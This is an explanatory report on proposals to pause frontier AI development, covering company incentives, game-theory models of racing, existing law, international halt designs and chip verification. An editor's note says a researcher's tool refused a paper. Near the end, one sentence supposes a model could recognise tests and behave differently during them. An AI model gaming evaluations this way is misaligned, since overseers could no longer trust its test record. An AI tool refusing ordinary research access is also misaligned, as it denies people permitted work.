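Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" might become OpenAI's excuse for disappointing training runs, since outsiders cannot tell which is the real reason. OpenAI had reason to want an excuse. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and some investors were unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But the same pressure made a real pause more costly. Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and the pause would affect later ones, so investors would not see most of the cost immediately.

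Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up money or part of its lead for safety. Tech Trenches quotes his claim that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are so close together. The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the company joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy.

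What a company asks lawmakers to do is a better test of its sincerity. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which only the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for an agency that could block models before such a risk was imminent. The company may have changed its mind, as it did within days about how far the bill should override state laws, and the next bill it supports will show which position it holds.

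Amodei's September essay was criticised on several grounds. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for marketing before the share listing, others thought it asked for far too little, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto takes Amodei at his word and looks for faults in the proposal itself, which is sensible because a company's motives for proposing a pause don't determine whether the pause is justified or long enough.

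Amodei has said "we would stop", but even on a charitable reading he names no test that would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his only objection is that rivals would continue. If he would not, he thinks the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk.

### Why a company hesitates to stop alone

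Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if both pause or both continue, but a company that continues alone takes 80. Each company that continues adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them 100. On average, they end up with:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
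| **A continues** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (70 rather than 50) or continues (30 rather than 10). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused.

The result depends on how much the disaster would cost the companies. If it cost each company 400, continuing alone would bring in 40, and each would do better to pause, whatever the other did. But a company cannot lose more than it has. Most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company that considered only its own losses would take too much risk.

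Amodei thinks a company can change these payoffs by setting a good example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the table, a company would benefit from pausing alone if doing so brought it better staff and loyal customers worth more than 20.

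There is some evidence that companies follow each other's example on less demanding measures. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, though Mowshowitz says neither has given them the full access it promised. Giving up months of progress would be a much larger sacrifice than hosting a few evaluators. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top", and so pushes others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges that the example works best when it comes from the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

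### When rivals would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem for two states that want superintelligence. Most of the researchers are from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In their model, each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both.

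A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. The catastrophe costs each state C, which can be much larger than the value of winning. When the rival pauses, a state should pause too if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, or 0.85, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the outcome. If the rival races, a state should still pause if:

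C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, q is one half. Putting the paper's three sets of values into the formulas gives these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
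| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The fourth, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees the pause as a chance to catch up. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, then with the values in the first row it pauses regardless once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard races until C reaches about 3.6.

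The model disproves the claim that rivals must always race. If catastrophe means extinction, many people would put C far above 9. A state that agreed, and that believed the 15 percent figure, should pause even if its rivals did not. Governments that race must therefore think the risk is lower, value winning more, or not reason as the model assumes.

The model makes a pause unusually attractive, because pausing removes all the risk and one state still wins superintelligence in the end even if both pause. It is therefore a better argument for careful development by both states than for a lasting ban. The model also assumes that someone always wins, so a higher σ makes the winner harder to predict but doesn't represent the possibility that superintelligence cannot be built.

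Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, acknowledge other simplifications. The states choose only once, between two extremes, and no third competitor can overtake them. The researchers expect more competitors would make a pause less likely. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but part of their evidence is President Biden's executive order, since revoked.

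Companies resemble the states in the model in some ways, and Subversion is close to what Anthropic feared when it withdrew its promise to pause. The most useful part of the model for companies is the range in which trust decides the outcome. A company in that range needs good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped too, rather than persuasion that AI is dangerous.

### Pausing together

Under coordinated pausing, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, companies would stop together. In the two-company example, an agreement to pause would raise each company's result from 30 to 50, but either could then gain another 20 by secretly continuing. The agreement would therefore need inspections, and nobody outside the companies could properly check the pauses of 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across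 the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

A company could instead promise to pause if all its rivals do. This protects it from losing its lead, but if one rival refuses, no company has to pause. Tech Trenches said an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. The promise would be more useful if it required a pause only from the few companies close enough to overtake the others.

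Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel's agreement to cut production. Good intentions do not necessarily make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court said that arguments against competition itself were for Congress to consider.

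A short, agreed pause tied to a specific danger might fare better in court than the engineers' ban, but companies would have to agree to it without knowing how a court would rule. They can avoid that legal risk by deciding separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, though each then has to worry that the other will continue. If a law required both to stop, neither would need an agreement with its rival.

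<!-- Note to the editor: the steps of Alaga and Schuett's scheme are left out. The researcher's tool refused the paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, so they were not filled in from memory. The competition-law passage rests on general legal knowledge, not on a page supplied. -->

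## How governments could order a halt and check that it holds

European and American authorities can already keep an AI model off the market. They have much less power to stop a company from training one, and an order in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. A worldwide halt would need new national laws and a way for rival states to check each other's compliance.

### What the law can already stop

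Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If the tests raise serious concern about a risk to the whole EU, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing to comply.

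The Act exempts research and development on a model before its release, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run. Its power over a company's internal use of a model is also unclear. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites legal research which found that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but says the practical details are undeveloped. In any case, the Commission would find it hard to reach a company that trained a model in California and never offered it in Europe.

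California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose reporting duties on developers, but neither can be used to stop training, internal use or release. California's reporting duties include summarising the risks from internal use. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. The penalties are small for a company as large as Anthropic. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, or about $1 million every 11 minutes.

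In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it pointed out that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. The suspension lasted 20 days, and the government then restricted access to OpenAI's models too, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. A government can therefore act quickly against a finished model, but an order against one company does little about a danger that its competitors' models share.

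Other countries mostly regulate what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer, and counts 90 prohibitions on uses of AI and 24 on capabilities. A ban on models able to help make a weapon could apply before release or even during training, whereas a ban on using AI to make one takes effect when somebody tries.

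Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study were legally binding. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all of the official testing bodies lacked the power to act on their findings, so they would have to ask someone else to stop a dangerous model.

### Where the United States stands

Trump opposes binding rules on AI. According to the L.A. Times, he argues that American law already bans companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause. But no federal law specifies which AI capabilities are too dangerous to develop. His administration rejects general limits but will intervene against particular models, as the June order shows.

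The administration's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could give auditors better information about when a halt is needed, but nobody would have the power to order one under it.

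Congress could give the federal government the power to order a halt. The FRONTIER Act, a bill described in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, would create an emergency shutdown power and make a new Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement. It would also permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules in this area, so nobody else could act if the official chose not to. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

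The November elections made a law more likely, but a presidential veto would be hard to overcome. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, possibly including "kill switches", could win such majorities, and that Congress could attach others to bills the president has to sign to keep the government running.

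### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for a stronger regulator than any of these existing laws provide. Mynavi News summarises his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it licenses, must test and audit the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
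3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
4. A new frontier model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help to improve its successors.
5. If a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The second and fifth principles would both allow a halt, but they could put the burden of proof on different parties. Suppose an agency can't tell whether a model would escape its developer's control. The second principle would require the agency to show that the risk was unacceptable, so training would probably continue. The fifth would require the company to show that its safeguards matched the model's capability, so training would stop. A halt meant to come before the danger is proved therefore depends mainly on the fifth principle, for which Amodei has not specified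 the thresholds.

He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. This seems right, because if an agency puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent and the company puts it at 0.1 percent, no existing test can show which estimate is correct.

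A rule can avoid some of these judgements by limiting something easier to measure. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the share of its computing power that a company uses to improve its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. Auditors would verify the figures, and the company would have to shift most of the research share to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they consider too short to prevent disaster by itself.

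Auditors can count chips more reliably than they can estimate the risk of catastrophe, but somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work, as with Anthropic's waiting period. A complete halt would be simpler to check because inspectors would not need to determine the purpose of any training they found. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers.

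The law has to cover enough AI research to delay dangerous capabilities. A halt on pretraining alone might achieve little, because other research would continue. Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the estimate is uncertain and he thinks it is slightly too low.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and exclude newcomers. Fist, Khan and colleagues share some of this concern in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they want the government to prepare for pacing. They would avoid creating any regulator likely to be misused,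 for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

A government could abuse such a power, for instance by halting a company that had criticised the president. But the June order suggests that officials can already stop a model without the process Amodei wants, so this danger exists even without a new law. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons, let a court review each order, and make each order lapse unless the agency renewed it. The halt should stay in force during the court's review, because the company could otherwise finish training before the court decided.

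These checks would protect less against a regulator that was too friendly to the companies. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows, and he worries that any company could satisfy the rules only on paper. Evaluators inside the companies could help detect this, as long as the companies could not choose or dismiss them.

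### Three designs for an international halt

A national law would not bind developers abroad. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think other countries would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

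Besides the training limits described earlier, their draft agreement would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Compute Pause Button" into chips and the rules for selling them.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a third design, the hardwired pause, which would change the chips factories are allowed to make. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describe it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint also published in English.

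| | MIRI agreement | Compute pause button | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Training above a compute limit that experts revise | Training new frontier models and making chips suitable for it |
| How it detects cheating | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | A chip registry, checks on buyers and audits of computing records | A register of existing chips, checks on their use and monitoring of chip factories |
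| Who enforces it | A council led by the United States and China | Governments, partly through limits built into the chips | The United States and China, helped by control of the supply chain |
| How long it lasts | Potentially decades | Temporarily | About ten years, perhaps longer |

The MIRI agreement has the broadest means of enforcement. States could restrict chip exports, impose sanctions, refuse visas and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and might help authoritarian governments, though they think the present race carries greater risks of that kind. They say the political will does not yet exist and propose reaching the agreement in stages.

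The pause button relies more on the hardware. One of its methods is offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. If the authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop by themselves, so the authority could impose a halt very quickly. However, the chips already in data centres were not built for this, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware methods are not ready.

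The experts would also keep the compute limit up to date by lowering it whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less training compute. But that model would already exist, so they would need to set the limit low enough to account for the next improvement in efficiency.

The hardwired pause relies on the fact that training a model repeatedly changes its weights, while running it does not. Manufacturers could build an approved model's weights into a chip's circuits, which would make the chip fast at running that model and useless for training another. Few customers want such chips now, because a better model soon makes them obsolete. If new frontier models stopped appearing, the chips would become a much better investment.

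Factories would switch to these chips, and older chips capable of training would gradually go out of use. People could keep using today's models, and companies could keep earning money from them. This would help reduce opposition to a halt, because so much money is at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. But Eichengreen and colleagues warn that developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists, and such companies might lobby to keep the halt long after it had stopped being useful.

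### Counting the chips

Verification lets one country confirm what another is doing without trusting it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes checks on training runs, safety tests, computing resources and how people use a model. Three designs for verification start with the chips because inspectors can count them.

Very few companies can make the equipment and parts needed for advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one supplier of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML in the Netherlands), three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, and one manufacturer, TSMC, that produces almost all advanced processors. It concludes that authorities could track new chips and, in the worst case, halt their production. It also concludes that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in a secret factory, because the plant would be too large and complex. ASML's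 machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, so the Netherlands and Germany could do a lot to enforce a halt, although neither has a leading AI developer.

Finding the chips that companies have already bought is harder. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian argues that these chips leave long paper trails, partly because businesses declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. Those records should help to find chips owned by ordinary companies, but a tax deduction would not persuade a government to declare a cluster it wanted to hide. Governments should therefore start tracking chips before a halt is needed.

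The scale of frontier training makes the largest violations easier to find. Fithian says training Astra took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. Including cooling, 100,000 H100 chips would use about 140 megawatts, or roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A country could not easily hide that from an opponent's satellites and spies. A run on 1,000 chips would be easier to hide, because it would use only about as much electricity as 1,000 homes and the chips could fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

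At the speed assumed earlier, those thousand chips would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a small hidden cluster does not immediately threaten a halt at the frontier. It becomes more dangerous if its owners find a way to train the same model with far less compute.

### Research that needs few chips

If secret research cut the compute needed threefold each year, after three years the thousand chips could train the same model in about three and a half months. A halt would probably slow such progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs. But inspectors who look only for huge data centres might miss a group of chips this small.

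*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers two ways a country could use secret research. The country could discover a better method in a hidden cluster, then use the method in a large data centre that inspectors monitor. The inspectors might catch this by checking what the data centre runs. The country could instead do both the research and the training in secret, which checks on monitored chips cannot rule out.

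In the MIRI agreement, interviews and whistleblowers are meant to close this gap. They are useful as long as the research needs many people, since any of them might talk. If AI systems did most of the work, inspectors would have fewer people to interview. Authorities could search people's exchanges with AI models for banned research, but they would have to monitor almost every cluster able to run a capable model, which would also invade a great deal of privacy.

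The hardwired pause has a related weakness. It would stop developers from changing a model's weights but let them run approved models faster and more cheaply. *Beyond Training* notes that an ability that usually takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model does much more work on each problem after training. Capability could therefore keep rising during the pause. Approved models might also help researchers design better training methods for use when the pause ended.

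Holliday replies that the new chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models. This is correct as long as the older chips go out of use. To limit the remaining danger, authorities would have to take into account what a model could do with much more computing power before approving it, and restrict the use of approved models for AI research.

Even without secret research, an agreement can weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if computing power keeps growing while both countries obey a pause, a country that later cheats can advance faster. Suppose a country that cheated at the start would need 12 months to train a model that gave it a decisive lead. If its stock of chips doubled each year, it would need six months if it cheated after one year, and three if it cheated after two. If the other country took four months to notice and respond,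 it could act in time at the start but not after two years.

In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation possible for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. Cheaper inspection methods would therefore be worth developing even if no halt were planned. Stopping growth in the number of chips that can be used for training would also help, and this is the main advantage of the hardwired pause over designs that only track those chips.

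A halt is also harder to enforce if countries stop at a higher level of AI capability. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Because AI models help to develop their successors, a cheat who starts from a higher level has better tools and less progress left to make before reaching dangerous capabilities. Inspectors therefore have less time to catch the cheat.

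*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies other changes that could make a halt unenforceable, including training spread across many sites, new ways of making chips and the release of dangerous models. Nobody can recall a released model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas inspectors can look for a hidden data centre.

### Whether the United States and China would agree

If American AI companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It argues that this reliance makes it unsafe to assume, as many opponents of a halt do, that China would continue while America stops.

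This is a good argument for a modest American slowdown, and it weakens the claim that the United States can do nothing alone. It gives less support to a unilateral halt lasting years, because Chinese companies can still make their own discoveries. The gap may also be smaller in some respects. Freedom Bunker reports that a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of Astra on one index. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is one of several Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

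Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so he considers an international agreement essential. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The American lead of six or seven months would give negotiators some time, but arms-control treaties have usually taken longer.

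After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. IFP, the research institute where Fist and Khan work, recommends using these talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Such preparation would be useful even if neither government wanted a halt yet, because an incident channel does not show either country how many chips the other is using.

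Hostile countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. But that treaty abolished whole classes of missile, so finding even one would prove cheating. Most AI chips in a monitored data centre would be legal, and inspectors would have to work out what the chips were being used for without learning every commercial and military secret on them.

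The hardwired pause assumes that both governments want to stop if each can be sure the other has. Holliday thinks this willingness may be the hardest part. Better inspection can help governments held back by mistrust, but it won't persuade one that wants superintelligence and thinks it can win.

### How a halt would end

An article from the National University of Singapore criticises a June report in which Anthropic discussed a possible pause. The company acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would decide, but did not answer those questions. The article argues that a pause without conditions for resuming only postpones the problem.

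A fixed date is the easiest condition to apply for ending a halt. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises, has the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Both countries would know how long they had to wait, and nobody would have to judge whether AI was safe, but development would resume even if it was not.

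Under the 2025 superintelligence statement, a halt would instead last until there was scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues quote this condition as the aim their agreement would serve. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a scientist and how many must agree. If resuming required 90 votes from a 100-person panel, eleven members who thought the problem could never be solved could keep the halt in place forever. A government that chose the panel could prevent this by leaving them out.

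Public support is easier to measure, though the results are harder to interpret. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. This is strong evidence of concern about the present pace, but it doesn't show whether people would accept a particular superintelligence after ten years of safety research. A vote in an elected legislature would give a clearer answer in the United States, but Chinese citizens have no comparable way to refuse, and people in most other countries would have no vote.

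Proof of safety would address the original reason for stopping, but testing alone cannot provide it. If a model behaved well in all of 30,000 representative tests, we could be 95 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. If people used it a billion times a day, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 failures daily, and a single one might be catastrophic. The model could also recognise the tests and behave differently during them. A developer would therefore need to explain why the model was safe without relying only on its test record, and independent experts would have to look for flaws in that explanation.

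Researchers would also need a way to gather evidence without ending the halt for everyone. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. They might train one model slightly above the limit and study it before anyone trained another. This seems safer than lifting the halt all at once, though a preserve would need excellent security because it would hold the world's most capable models.

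Lifting the halt in steps would also limit the jump from stockpiled chips. The risk of waiting matters too, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models it by assuming that the existing model could still do harm throughout a pause. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total risk, because the model held during the wait is more dangerous by then. These figures assume that the risk from new capabilities rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster, rapid catch-up after the pause could make even an early pause harmful.

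The rule for a tied decision may matter as much as the condition for ending the halt. The MIRI agreement's council would begin with only the United States and China. If both had to agree to end the halt, either could prolong it indefinitely, whereas if both had to agree to continue it, either could end it as soon as it thought it could win the race. The first rule is safer when the main fear is extinction, but a country would be more willing to accept it if independent scientists regularly reviewed the evidence and published their reasons for keeping the halt.

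<!-- Note to the editor: Illinois law is left out because no page supplied describes it. The October 2026 hardwired-pause report itself was not found; the account rests on its authors' article and interview. The 90/24 count comes from the section brief and fits the study abstract's "nearly four times". Details of the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act rest partly on general legal knowledge and should be checked against the texts. Whether the US-China exchange due by November took place was not checked. -->
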